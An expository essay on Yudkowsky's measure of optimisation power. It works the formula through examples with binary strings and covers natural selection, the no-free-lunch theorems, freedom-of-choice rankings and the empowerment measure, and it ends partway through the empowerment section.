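# How to measure optimisation power: criteria of success, mere possibility and rate of change

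## What optimisation power is and how it is scored

Optimisation power is a proposed measure of how strongly a process pushes outcomes towards a small set of good ones. Roughly, it is how unlikely it would be to get a result that good by luck. The process can involve a mind, as when an engineer designs a machine, or no mind, as in natural selection. The idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and artificial intelligence researcher, who developed it in a series of blog posts in 2008.

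Yudkowsky's usual illustration is a car. Suppose the owner of a working car wants to travel, and someone jumbles all its parts (or all its atoms) at random. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, the book version of one of the 2008 posts, he points out that the result would very probably not be a vehicle of any kind, not even a cart with wheels, let alone one that the owner would rank level with the original. So the car is an extremely improbable arrangement of its own parts, relative to what a traveller wants. A random jumble is just as unlikely to produce any particular heap of scrap as it is to produce that exact car. The car is special because so few arrangements are as good for travelling, and somebody has to supply that standard.

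*Optimization* (2008) works through the same case with a Toyota Corolla, which has very roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Very few arrangements of those atoms are vehicles, and most of those are worse than the Corolla. Shuffling only the parts of the air conditioner gives thousands of new configurations, nearly all of which are the same car without working air conditioning. The Corolla is not optimal, since a tiny fraction of designs would be faster or safer. Yudkowsky still calls it optimised, because its designers had to hit a very small target in the space of designs to get a working car at all.

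The measure always uses an outcome's improbability under a random draw, even though the same outcome may be close to certain once an optimisation process is at work. Audiences tend to object that creationists argue the same way when they say that shaking a box of atoms will never produce a rabbit. Yudkowsky replies that creationists are right about the box but leave out natural selection, which non-randomly retains some chance mutations and loses others, and which produced rabbits after a few billion years.

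### The formula

Scoring the car requires an *outcome space*, a *criterion of success* and a *baseline*. The outcome space is the set of all outcomes that count as possible in a given measurement. The criterion of success ranks outcomes as better or worse, or separates successes from failures. A criterion that ranks outcomes from worst to best, with ties allowed, is an *ordering*. *Aiming at the Target* (2008) gives the example A < B ~ C < D ~ E, in which D and E tie for best, B and C tie below them, and A comes last. The baseline is the set of probabilities that outcomes would have if the process in question were absent. In the simplest case, the baseline gives every outcome the same probability, so scoring only requires counting outcomes.

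*Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) sets out the recipe. Count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, including that outcome itself. Divide by the number of all outcomes. The result is the relative size of the target, say one in a million. Then take the reciprocal, and take its logarithm to base two. In symbols, write Ω for the outcome space, x for the outcome achieved, and y ≥ x for "y is at least as good as x":

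optimisation power of x = −log₂ ( number of y in Ω with y ≥ x ⁄ number of all outcomes in Ω )

If the baseline makes some outcomes more likely than others, the formula uses the total baseline probability of all outcomes at least as good as x instead of the fraction. Biologists apply the same formula to the share of genetic sequences that can do a given job, and call the result functional information. In the five-letter example, with equal probabilities, two of the five outcomes are at least as good as D, so a process that achieves D scores log₂(5/2), or 1.32 bits. A process that ends with A scores zero, since every outcome is at least as good as A.

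The unit is the *bit*, and each additional bit halves the target's share of the baseline. A random draw would do as well as a one-bit result half the time, and as well as a 20-bit result about once in a million draws. Yudkowsky uses logarithms because the fractions soon become unmanageable. Someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as Shakespeare's, and a trillion is only about 40 bits.

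*Measuring Optimization Power* illustrates the physical side of this with a switch. Suppose that one position saves the world and the other destroys it, and nobody knows which way the switch is set. Forcing it into the good position is worth one bit. By the second law of thermodynamics, the disorder that leaves the switch has to go somewhere else, for instance into a photon of waste heat, but nobody cares about the photon. On Yudkowsky's account, optimisation is possible only because orderings are sensitive to a few things and indifferent to nearly everything else. If people cared equally about every particle, creating order in one place would always create an equal amount of disorder that mattered just as much elsewhere.

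### Ten binary digits

Exact arithmetic is easier with an outcome space small enough to count, which the space of possible cars is not. A simpler example is the set of all strings of ten binary digits, such as 0110100111. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, of them. The ordering ranks strings by their number of ones, with more being better. The baseline is ten tosses of a fair coin, so every string is equally probable.

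| Ones in the string | Strings with exactly that many | Strings at least as good | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 9 | 10 | 11 | 6.54 |
| 8 | 45 | 56 | 4.19 |
| 7 | 120 | 176 | 2.54 |
| 6 | 210 | 386 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 252 | 638 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 1 | 1,024 | 0 |

Eleven strings are at least as good as a string with nine ones: the ten strings with nine ones, including itself, and the all-ones string. It therefore scores log₂(1024/11), or about 6.54 bits. The all-ones string scores the maximum of 10 bits because no other string is as good.

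The steps in the last column are uneven. Going from five ones to six adds about 0.7 bits, while going from nine to ten adds 3.46, although each step changes a single digit. Bits measure rarity, and the formula considers only which outcome is better, not *how much* better. Some people regard that as a defect. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) looks for a measure based on utility functions, which assign each outcome a number for how good it is, and concludes that more work is needed to find one.

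A string with five ones, the most common result of the coin tosses, scores 0.68 bits without any optimisation, so a positive score is unremarkable. The formula guarantees that chance alone will reach a score of b bits or more with probability at most 1 in 2ᵇ. For example, nine or more ones will turn up about once in 93 draws.

The same string's score also changes when the criterion changes. If zeros are good and ones are bad, 1,023 strings are at least as good as the string with nine ones, so its score falls from 6.54 bits to about 0.001. If the criterion is instead a pass mark of nine or more ones, the all-ones string falls from 10 bits to 6.54, because it ties with the ten other strings that pass.

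Yudkowsky describes the score as a measure of how surprised one should be by an outcome if no optimisation process were present, and he infers that a highly optimised outcome is strong evidence that such a process produced it. A reader commenting under *Measuring Optimization Power* found a gap in that inference. Suppose any optimiser is known to achieve at least 100 bits. An outcome worth 10 bits is then evidence against an optimiser, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 draws. The reader is right, and I think most statisticians would agree, because evidence depends on how probable the outcome is both with and without an optimiser, and the score covers only the case without one.

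### One concept for minds and for natural selection

*My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky, 2008) suggests why one measure might cover both engineers, who plan, and natural selection, which does not. In 2002, Yudkowsky was writing about how natural selection had produced human intelligence, and he saw the two as opposites, one blind and the other able to look ahead. He then tried to write a science-fiction story about an imaginary physical effect that neither thought nor evolved, but constrained what could happen. If the effect forced event C to occur, it also forced B, which led to C, and A, which led to B. He asked what this effect had in common with intelligence and natural selection, and concluded that each "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible".

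He prefers this wording to the more usual "achieving goals". A goal, he argues, is a mentalistic notion: people who imagine a goal also imagine somebody wanting it, and soon they are debating whether the goal is wise or freely chosen. Those debates don't apply to a physical process that narrows the range of outcomes just by running. In the comments under *Optimization*, he gives another reason for saying "optimization processes" instead of optimisers. A nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science as well as more than one crew of people, so there is no single optimiser.

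The concept is also meant to help with prediction. A person playing chess against the computer Deep Blue can predict its victory far more easily than its moves. In billiards, by contrast, predicting where the balls will stop normally requires following every collision. *Optimization* recommends the concept for cases like the chess game, where the outcome is easier to predict than the steps leading to it.

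None of this makes evolution and thought the same kind of thing, and Yudkowsky complains about people who lump them together. He also calls the shared description an approximation, since neither humans nor evolution have consistent preferences. Sometimes the approximation fails outright. One variant of a gene can beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first, and a population going round that loop has no ordering to climb and so no score. (Power is also separate from intelligence in his scheme, where intelligence is power divided by the resources spent.)

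### Descent with modification

Natural selection works on a wider kind of process, *descent with modification*, in which things leave copies that differ from them and later copies inherit the differences. *Selection* is a systematic difference in how many copies the variants leave, caused by how the variants differ. The most cited statement of what it requires comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, lists three conditions:

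1. Individuals in a population vary in form, physiology and behaviour.
2. Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to later generations, so that fitness is heritable.

The third condition is slightly stronger than it needs to be. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) describes an imaginary population in which tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, and height runs in families. The next generation will be taller on average, even if height makes no difference to reproduction from then on. This requires height to be heritable, but not fitness. Lewontin's later wording requires only variation, inheritance of the variation, and differences in the number of offspring.

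Lewontin's conditions don't specify a mechanism of inheritance, so culture would serve as well as genes. They don't require scarcity either, since two strains of bacteria with different division times undergo selection even when food is plentiful. Nor do they require organisms. Lewontin describes experiments in which Spiegelman and colleagues put RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information, into a mixture with its building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced mutants, some of which copied faster than the original. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, this mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1, whereas without it both doubled every minute. If both kept doubling at those rates in the chemical, the ratio of mutant to original would grow more than a thousandfold in 41 minutes.

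The RNA mutant wins on speed, which is easy to overlook in a definition that counts offspring. In an example from Godfrey-Smith, individuals of types A and B all split into exactly two, but A takes one day and B takes two. Each individual has the same number of offspring, so counting them shows no difference in fitness. Yet A multiplies by 2 every day and B by only √2, about 1.41, so A takes over the population.

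### Two disputed points

Both questions that the formula leaves open came up in June 2009, in the comments on a post on the discussion site LessWrong. The post, *If it looks like utility maximizer and quacks like utility maximizer* (taw, 2009), argued that agents behave like maximisers only of whatever some selection process has favoured. Vladimir Nesov replied that even a one-in-a-billion chance of inventing agriculture or flight, so that selection can then act on the success, is tremendous optimisation power. Another commenter, Cyan, saw no sense in calling a mere possibility optimisation power, and asked how a possibility could be a "success" without a criterion for success. Cyan added that a useful concept must account for the mechanics of descent with modification and, outside selection processes, for the rate of change.

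The ten-digit strings show where each dispute starts. To apply the formula, we need an achieved outcome x and an ordering to rank it by. A process that might produce ten ones but has not done so gives us no x, and we have no ordering if nobody has said that ones are good. Can possible outcomes count as successes when no criterion is given?

The formula also doesn't account for time or the number of attempts. A string with nine ones scores 6.54 bits whether the process found it on the first try or the millionth. Cyan asked for a rate only for processes without selection, but types A and B differ only in speed, which is a reason to ask for a rate under selection too. Must a useful measure for a process of descent with modification include a rate of change?

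## Whether possibilities can count as successes without a criterion

The formula for optimisation power uses the ordering only to pick out the outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. Suppose a process produces the string 0110100111, and nobody has said what makes one string better than another. The denominator of the fraction is still known, because the outcome space has 1,024 members and the baseline is ten tosses of a fair coin. But the numerator is undetermined. The set of strings "at least as good as 0110100111" must include that string, but each of the other 1,023 could be in or out. That leaves 2¹⁰²³ candidate sets, ranging in size from one member to 1,024, so the score could be anything from 10 bits down to zero.

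Vladimir Nesov saw tremendous optimisation power in a one-in-a-billion chance of inventing flight. If he names no criterion, he needs some other way to fill this gap. There are four obvious ways to try, and we can check each way exactly because there are few enough ten-digit strings.

### Counting every possible outcome as a success

The most literal way to treat possibilities as successes is to count every string as a success. Then all 1,024 strings are at least as good as 0110100111, so the share is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the score is 0 bits. An engineer who sets all ten digits to 1 and someone who picks them by tossing coins both score 0 bits, because every possible outcome counts as a success.

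Counting only the strings that a process could actually produce, as a defender of possibility might suggest, makes things worse, because processes with fewer possibilities then score higher, which is the opposite of what the defender wanted. A broken printer that can only print 0000000000 has one possible outcome, so its target is 1/1,024 of the space and it scores 10 bits. The coin tosser, who could produce any string, still scores zero.

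### Making each outcome its own target

At the other extreme, the target could be just the string that the process produced. One string out of 1,024 gives 10 bits. But this holds for any string, so the engineer, the coin tosser and the broken printer all score 10.

With a proper ordering that stays the same for all draws, random draws reach 10 bits at most once in 1,024 times on average. The coin tosser reaches 10 bits every time because the ordering changes to put whichever string comes up at the top. The heap of scrap from the jumbled car would also get the maximum score if the ordering were chosen afterwards to put that exact heap at the top.

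The 10 bits are the number of binary digits needed to write the string down. This is a valid quantity in information theory, but it is unrelated to how well anybody did.

### Choosing the criterion after seeing the result

The *Texas sharpshooter fallacy* is choosing a standard of success to fit a result and then treating the result as a success by that standard. The name comes from a joke about a Texan who fires at the side of a barn and calls himself a sharpshooter after painting a target around the tightest cluster of holes.

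This is easy to do with strings. Given 0110100111, we can rank all strings by the number of positions in which they agree with it. This is a genuine ordering, with the same counts at each level as the ordering by number of ones: one string agrees in all ten positions, ten agree in nine, and so on. The string 0110100111 ranks first, with 10 bits. If the coins had given 1100010110, the same method would have ranked that string first.

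The economist Robin Hanson raised this problem in the comments under *Optimization*. He wrote that unless we narrow down the possible preferences in advance, we might explain any behaviour as the optimisation of some preferences, though this rarely seems to cause trouble in practice. Yudkowsky replied that a belief about what a system prefers has to make predictions in advance, or at least make some outcomes more surprising than others. People do infer criteria from behaviour, but they have to check those criteria against outcomes they did not use to infer them.

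In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky gives the example of somebody tossing a coin 30 times and getting a random-looking result. How do we know that no mind wanted exactly that string? He answers that a story about what a mind wants should shorten the whole description of events. Here, describing the wish takes 30 binary digits and saves 30 in describing the result, so including the mind makes the description no shorter.

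The fallacy also has a milder form, in which people choose afterwards from a short list of sensible criteria. Suppose they would count either many ones or many zeros as a success. Nine or more ones turn up about once in 93 draws, but nine or more of *either* digit turn up about once in 47. With k criteria to choose from, the probability of reaching b bits by chance on at least one of them is at most k/2ᵇ, so subtracting log₂k bits from the score restores the guarantee. Choosing between two criteria therefore lowers the score by 1 bit, and a string with nine ones drops from 6.54 bits to 5.54. If all 1,024 orderings of the form "agreement with this string" are allowed, the correction is 10 bits, and the sharpshooter's score falls from 10 bits to 0.

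A criterion we learn of only after the draw can still be valid, though, if it would have been the same whatever the result. If 0110100111 turns out to open a lock that somebody set last week, the draw had no influence on the lock's combination, so we can credit the string with its 10 bits.

### Averaging over every ordering

Someone with no criterion could also try to treat all criteria equally, by scoring a string under every strict ordering (an ordering without ties) and averaging the scores.

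The two-digit strings 00, 01, 10 and 11 have 24 strict orderings. The string 01 takes each of the four places in six of them. It scores log₂(4/1) = 2 bits in first place, log₂(4/2) = 1 bit in second, log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits in third and log₂(4/4) = 0 bits in last, so its average across the orderings is 3.415/4, or about 0.85 bits. The other three strings have the same average.

With N strings, any given string takes each place from 1 to N in an equal share of the orderings, and in place k it scores log₂(N/k). So

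average score = (1/N) × [log₂(N/1) + log₂(N/2) + … + log₂(N/N)] = log₂N − (1/N) × log₂(N!)

where N! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to N. For N = 1,024, log₂(N!) is about 8,769. Dividing by 1,024 gives 8.56, and 10 − 8.56 is about 1.44 bits. (For very large N, the average approaches 1/ln 2, which is 1.4427.) The all-ones string gets 1.44 bits, and so does every other string.

A score of 1.44 bits, though not zero, represents no optimisation at all. A coin tosser gets the same score on average under any *single* strict ordering, since a fair draw is equally likely to land in each place and the sum is the same as in the average over all orderings. Averaging over all orderings gives that score to everyone who delivers a string without regard to the ordering, however deliberately they chose it.

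In a related remark in *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky writes that optimisation is futile for anyone with "maxentropy preferences", meaning preferences that are as disordered as possible. He compares this to the no-free-lunch theorems.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

The theorems in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) concern search over a finite set of candidate solutions, with a finite set of possible values. A *problem* is any assignment of values to candidates. A search algorithm evaluates one candidate at a time, without repeating any, and uses all its results so far to choose the next. Its performance can be any function of the values found after a given number of evaluations, such as the best value.

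Wolpert and Macready prove that any two algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible problems, if every problem gets equal weight. Over all problems, a hill climber, which moves to better neighbours, is on average no better at finding a maximum than a hill descender, which moves to worse ones, or than picking candidates at random.

The proof relies on a symmetry. If every problem has equal weight, then among the problems that agree with what a searcher has seen so far, each unvisited candidate is equally likely to have any of the values. So it makes no difference which candidate the searcher visits next, at this step or any later one.

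If exactly one of four candidates is a success, there are four possible problems, one for each place the success could be. A searcher who checks the candidates in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 needs one, two, three or four looks, depending on the problem, for an average of 2.5. The other 23 orders have the same average. Sroka (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, ran all 24 orders on the 16 ways of giving four points a value of 0 or 1, and the results fitted the theorem. Sroka then built new sets of problems by adding and subtracting the original ones, and some orders did consistently better than others on these. The searchers never reacted to what they found, so the test illustrates the symmetry but is weak evidence about real search methods.

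The average over strict orderings has the same symmetry. Wolpert and Macready point out that their result still holds if the average covers only the permutations of a single ranking, and any strict ordering of the 1,024 strings is a permutation of any other. The average therefore depends on how many strings a searcher looks at, not on which ones. A searcher who looks at one string averages the 1.44 bits, and one who looks at two and keeps the better averages about 2.15 bits. A searcher who can look at all 1,024 gets the full 10 bits under every ordering.

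A clever searcher does have an advantage when the ordering has a pattern. If more ones are better, a searcher can flip the ten digits one after another and keep each flip that adds a one. This reaches the all-ones string in at most 11 looks. According to Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, when the theorem applies, any searcher needs an average of (|X| + 1)/(n + 1) looks to find one of n successes among |X| candidates. For one success among 1,024 strings, that is 512.5. The flipping method beats this because strings that differ in one digit have nearly the same number of ones. If we scattered the same values over the strings at random, the searcher would learn nothing from a string's neighbours.

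### The objection that real problems are special

The standard objection is that nobody faces all possible problems with equal probability. Wolpert and Macready write that this is certainly true of any practitioner, and that they chose an even spread over problems for theoretical reasons more than practical ones.

Later work shows that the even spread is unusual. According to Igel and Toussaint's *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, if all problems in a set are equally likely, the theorem holds exactly when the set is *closed under permutation*, meaning that whenever it contains a problem, it also contains every problem made by shuffling the same values among the candidates. Such sets are extremely rare. The paper's formula for their number gives 511 sets out of about 10⁷⁷ for yes-or-no problems on strings of three binary digits.

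This count alone proves little, because the problems people care about could form one of the rare sets. Igel and Toussaint recognise this and add a better argument. Real candidates usually have neighbours, and real values usually don't jump by the largest possible amount from one neighbour to the next. A set of problems with any such limit on steepness isn't closed under shuffling the values. For instance, the number of ones in a string changes by only 1 when one digit flips. Shuffling the values could put a string with value 0 next to a string with value 10, which the limit rules out.

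Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, offer some evidence from real data, although it concerns a related theorem about learning from labelled examples. Almost no set of labels drawn uniformly at random can be compressed much. Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real image collections and tables, and most of these label sets shrank far below the length random labels would need.

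The objection is correct, but it shows less than it might seem to. If a set isn't closed under permutation, it follows only that at least one measure of performance separates at least one pair of algorithms, which *Optimization of Sums of Bivariate Functions* (2025) describes as a rather weak conclusion. In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) replace the uniform distribution over problems with one that favours simple problems, meaning those that a short computer program can generate. Some algorithms then do better on average than others. But they also prove that, under weak assumptions, no algorithm that a computer can run does much better than random search, even with this preference for simplicity.

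The theorem also differs from real search in that its searchers never visit a candidate twice. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that algorithms that revisit candidates break the closure condition too. Natural selection revisits old variants all the time, because the same mutations recur. This matters because, as Sroka mentions, William Dembski has used the theorems in arguments related to intelligent design. The theorems would count against natural selection only if fitness were scattered over genetic sequences without any pattern, but close relatives with nearly identical sequences usually have similar fitness.

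Wolpert's own reply to the objection is the most useful one for scoring. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he denies that the theorems were ever an argument for an even spread. He also argues that showing the real spread to be uneven doesn't tell anyone which algorithm to use, because that depends on *how* it is uneven.

The same goes for averaging over orderings. Suppose we put a weight of three quarters on "more ones are better" and one quarter on "more zeros are better". The all-ones string then averages 7.5 bits and the all-zeros string 2.5 bits. These scores differ only because the weights favour ones. Equal weights on the two orderings still favour lopsided strings, since they give 5 bits to each of the two extreme strings but only 0.68 bits to a string with five ones. So anyone who defends the average by appealing to the special character of real problems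 has supplied a criterion, in the form of weights.

### Possible, probable and achieved success

Counting possibilities as successes is appealing partly because people confuse the claims that success is possible, that it is probable, and that it has happened.

In the library of Jorge Luis Borges's story *The Library of Babel* (1941), every literary success is possible, though no one has optimised anything. The library holds every possible book of 410 pages, with 40 lines to a page, about 80 characters to a line and 25 characters to choose from. That makes about 10¹˒⁸³⁴˒⁰⁹⁷ books. One of them contains a play as good as any of Shakespeare's, but vastly more contain gibberish. Specifying one particular book takes about 6.1 million bits, as much as writing it out, so a librarian who wants the play is no better off than a writer with a blank notebook of 410 pages.

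Calling success probable is a stronger claim than calling it possible, and the probability of success can differ greatly between processes that can all succeed. For example, success might mean getting nine or more ones in a ten-digit string.

| Process | Is success possible? | Probability of success | Average score if more ones are better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printer stuck on zeros | No | 0 | 0 bits |
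| Fair coin | Yes | 1.1% | 1.08 bits |
| Coin that lands on one 90% of the time | Yes | 73.6% | 7.00 bits |

The fair coin and the loaded coin can produce exactly the same strings, so a measure based on possibility alone can't tell them apart. (With unlimited tosses, even the fair coin is certain to succeed eventually, but that is a point about the number of trials.)

Achieved success depends on what happened in a particular run, and the formula scores whichever string came up. The loaded coin is likely to succeed, but about 6% of the time it gives just seven ones, and that string scores 2.54 bits. A string with nine ones scores 6.54 bits even when it comes from the fair coin, which is unlikely to succeed.

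Nesov's example makes more sense as a claim about probability than about possibility. Suppose a process has one chance in 10⁹ of producing a flying animal, and the chance without it would be one in 10³⁰. The process has made flight 10²¹ times more probable, an increase of about 70 bits, even if flight never appears. So a tiny chance of success can be a sign of very strong optimisation, as Nesov said. But we can't tell whether a one-in-a-billion chance is impressive without a criterion, which here is flight, and a figure for the chance without the process.

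Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* similarly suggests scoring a plan by how improbably high its expected value is among all possible plans, so a good plan can get credit even if it fails through bad luck. This requires the probable consequences of each plan and a utility function, because an ordering of outcomes isn't enough to weigh a small chance of a great result against a large chance of a fair one. Judging merely probable success therefore takes a more detailed criterion than judging achieved success.

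Cyan was right that even the weakest claim about success, that it is possible, needs some criterion. We can say that 1111111111 is possible without ranking anything, but saying that *success* is possible means that at least one possible outcome is a success.

### Processes that open up new outcomes

The strongest argument for counting possibilities as successes without a criterion comes from processes that expand the set of possible outcomes. The first animals with nervous systems made a huge range of behaviour possible, and that seems notable even though nobody had yet ranked those behaviours.

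Roko made a version of this point in the comments on *Optimization*, while arguing about whether a future technological upheaval would count as optimisation. Roko held that optimising over a fixed set of states is a different kind of process from one that also changes how the states are described. Yudkowsky replied that such changes just provide new routes to old goals. People who drill for geothermal energy to light their homes want what candle-makers wanted, although the candle-makers knew nothing of the physics. He accepted that people might have to restate their basic values when their picture of the world changes. Roko answered that the values themselves can be new. For example, an adult can value mathematical elegance or fine literature, but a three-year-old can't even state such values.

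We can model new outcomes becoming possible by adding an eleventh digit to the strings, which doubles the outcome space to 2,048. The old strings are those with 0 in the new position, and the other 1,024 are new. None of the four ways of doing without a criterion gives the process any credit for this. If every string is a success, the score is still 0 bits. If each string is its own target, the score rises to 11 bits, but someone tossing eleven coins also gets 11 bits. A criterion chosen afterwards can rank any string highest, new or old. The average score over all strict orderings is still about 1.44 bits.

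Two claims still hold without a criterion of success. The first is that there are now twice as many possible strings, and there are formal measures of how many options a process leaves open. The second is that adding outcomes never makes the best available one worse. Under any ordering, the best of the 2,048 strings is at least as good as the best of the original 1,024, and in half of all strict orderings it is strictly better.

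That is an achievement, but it only benefits someone who can choose among the outcomes and has a criterion to choose by. A coin tosser gets nothing from the guarantee and may even do worse. If the only good strings are the 11 old ones with at least nine 1s, adding the eleventh digit cuts the chance of tossing a good string from about 1 in 93 to about 1 in 186.

Roko's case is harder because the process produces new values as well as new outcomes. An adult who loves mathematics can sincerely rank a life with mathematics in it above anything a three-year-old could have asked for. But a different upbringing would have produced an adult who ranks some other life first, just as sincerely. The criterion depends on the result, which was also the problem with the Texan's target. The adult's ranking therefore can't show that growing up was a success, although it is still a good guide to what the adult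 should do next and can be used to judge later outcomes.

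## Measures that count options instead of successes

Adding an eleventh digit to the strings made 1,024 new outcomes possible without making any of them good. Economists and computer scientists have tried to measure that kind of gain by counting the options somebody has. Their measures improve on the four ways of scoring a string without a criterion, because they include a person or machine that can choose among the outcomes.

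### Ranking menus by size

Economists call the set of options open to a person a *menu*, or an opportunity set. Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu asked how to rank menus by the freedom of choice they offer, if freedom is valuable in itself and not just as a way of getting something better. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990), they proposed three axioms:

1. All menus with a single option offer equal freedom.
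2. A menu with two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change how they compare, and neither does removing an option that they share.

They also required the ranking to be transitive, so that if A offers at least as much freedom as B, and B at least as much as C, then A offers at least as much as C. The only ranking that meets all these conditions orders menus by the number of options alone.

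The proof begins by swapping one option in any menu, a, for an option b from outside it. By the first axiom, {a} and {b} offer equal freedom. By the third axiom, they remain equal as the rest of the menu is added to both, one option at a time, so the swap makes no difference. Such swaps can turn any menu into any other of the same size, so all menus of the same size offer equal freedom. By the second axiom, {a, b} offers more freedom than {a}. Adding the same further options to both keeps the first ahead, so a menu with one more option always ranks higher.

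In *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster, 2010), the economist James Foster weakens the axioms to find out which of them requires us to measure freedom by counting options. If we require only that adding a second option doesn't reduce freedom, one other ranking becomes possible, in which all menus tie. If we also drop the part of the third axiom about removing options, the possible rankings are those that count options up to some limit and ignore any beyond it. So the first axiom is the main reason we end up counting options. It implies that someone whose only possible career is one they love has exactly as much freedom as someone whose only possible career is one they hate.

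The economist Amartya Sen objected that, on a pure count, someone choosing between a bad, an awful and a dismal option has as much freedom as someone choosing between a great, a terrific and a wonderful one. By that count, a dreadful fourth option would give the first person more freedom. Foster thinks the count is reasonable if we know nothing about the quality of the options. But people usually have preferences, and supporters of the first axiom then have to explain why we should ignore those preferences.

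Counting options also assumes that the person gets to choose among them. Foster points out that if the choice is made at random, an extra option of below-average quality makes the person worse off. If an enemy chooses, an extra option can only do harm. The person tossing eleven coins has the same problem, since chance determines the result.

### Repairs to the count

One repair is to count only the options that a reasonable person might choose. *On Preference and Freedom* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1998) develops a version of this that starts from a list of the preference orderings a reasonable person could have, and counts the options that come top of the menu under at least one of them. Under this measure, a café that adds bleach to a menu of tea and coffee still offers two options. The repair doesn't fully meet Sen's objection, because all three dreadful options still count if reasonable people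 disagree about which is least bad.

Foster's own measure, *effective freedom*, does better. It also starts from a list of orderings the person might turn out to have. One menu offers at least as much effective freedom as another if its best option is at least as good as the other's best under every ordering on the list. If all the orderings put each of Sen's good options above each of his bad ones, a menu with even one good option offers more effective freedom than any menu without one, however long.

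This measure can also rank menus of equal size. Foster imagines a film fan called Kamala, who on some nights wants many dance scenes and few fights, and on other nights the reverse. Of four films, w has the most dancing relative to fighting, followed by x, y and z. The menu {w, z} ranks above {x, y} because it has the best film for either mood. However, some menus can't be compared. {w} is better on a dancing night and {z} on a fighting night, so neither offers more effective freedom.

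The result depends heavily on which orderings are on the list. If there is only one, only the best option matters. When the list includes every logically possible ordering, one menu ranks above another only if it contains everything on the other menu and something more.

Kenneth Arrow, another economist, instead gave each possible utility function a probability and scored a menu by the average value of its best option. Foster notes that this can produce the plain count again if all orderings are possible and equally likely. Suppose somebody gets a menu of ten-digit strings, then learns which strict ordering of all 1,024 strings applies, and picks the best string on the menu. This is the same as a searcher looking at several strings and keeping the best, so the average score over all strict orderings depends only on the number of strings on the menu and rises with each one added.

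So ranking menus by size gives the same order as ranking them by average success, with every possible criterion weighted equally. Pattanaik and Xu didn't derive the count that way, and nobody has to interpret it that way. But it is hard to say what a longer menu is good for without weighting criteria somehow, and equal weighting is the one that fits the count.

Another fix is to measure how much the options differ. Someone who can travel by red bus or blue bus seems to have less choice than someone who can travel by bus or train. Foster mentions a proposal by Klemisch-Ahlert (1993) to look at the characteristics of the options instead of their number. If the options are strings, we could count the digits in which they differ. The menu {0000000000, 0000000001} then offers much less variety than {0000000000, 1111111111}, although each has two strings. But that ranking may be wrong if the last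 digit alone decides whether a lock opens. We have to say which differences matter before we can measure variety, and even then a set of terrible options can rank above a set of good ones because it is more varied.

*A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* (Gustafsson, 2020) calls it fairly uncontroversial that more freedom of choice tends to help people get better outcomes, but controversial that freedom has value of its own. The first claim relies on a criterion for better outcomes, so only the second would give options value when no outcome is better than any other.

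### Empowerment

Counting options gets harder when actions have uncertain results, or when several actions have the same result. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, replaced the count with a quantity from information theory. One of their inspirations was the board game Othello, in which players do better on average if they seek *mobility*, meaning a large number of available moves. (Mobility isn't the aim of the game, though. The player with more discs at the end wins.)

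*Empowerment* is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what the agent later senses. Write A for a sequence of n actions, and S for the sensor reading after the last of them. Then

empowerment = the maximum of I(A; S) over all probability distributions for A

where I(A; S), the *mutual information*, is the average number of bits that somebody learns about the chosen actions by looking at the sensor reading. The distribution that gives the maximum is only a device for the calculation. The agent doesn't have to behave that way.

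When the result of each action is certain, empowerment is the base-two logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can bring about. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same reading therefore has 0 bits of empowerment, while one that can produce either of two readings has 1 bit. Noise reduces empowerment, so an agent that can set one binary digit has only 0.53 bits if the digit then flips by accident 10% of the time.

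Empowerment can differ between two people even when the same outcomes are possible for both. An engineer who can set all ten digits of a binary string has 10 bits of empowerment. Someone whose string is decided by ten coin tosses could get any of the same 1,024 strings but has 0 bits, because nothing they do affects which string comes up.

In a companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin and colleagues calculate empowerment for an agent on an endless square grid. At each step the agent can move to one of the four neighbouring squares or stay put, and its sensor gives its position. It can reach 5 squares in one step, so its one-step empowerment is log₂5, or 2.32 bits. There are 25 sequences of two actions, but they lead to only 13 different squares, so two-step empowerment is log₂13, or 3.70 bits. In n steps the agent can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 squares, which gives 61 squares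 and an empowerment of 5.93 bits for five steps.

Putting a box on the grid changes these figures. The table gives five-step empowerment at different distances from the box.

| Box | Does the sensor register the box? | Five-step empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Yes or no | 5.86 to 5.93 bits, lower near the box |
| Pushable | Yes | 5.93 to 7.79 bits, higher near the box |
| Pushable | No | 5.93 bits everywhere |

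A fixed box blocks the agent's way to some squares. If the agent can push the box, it can reach about 220 combinations of its own position and the box's, but these count only if the sensor detects the box.

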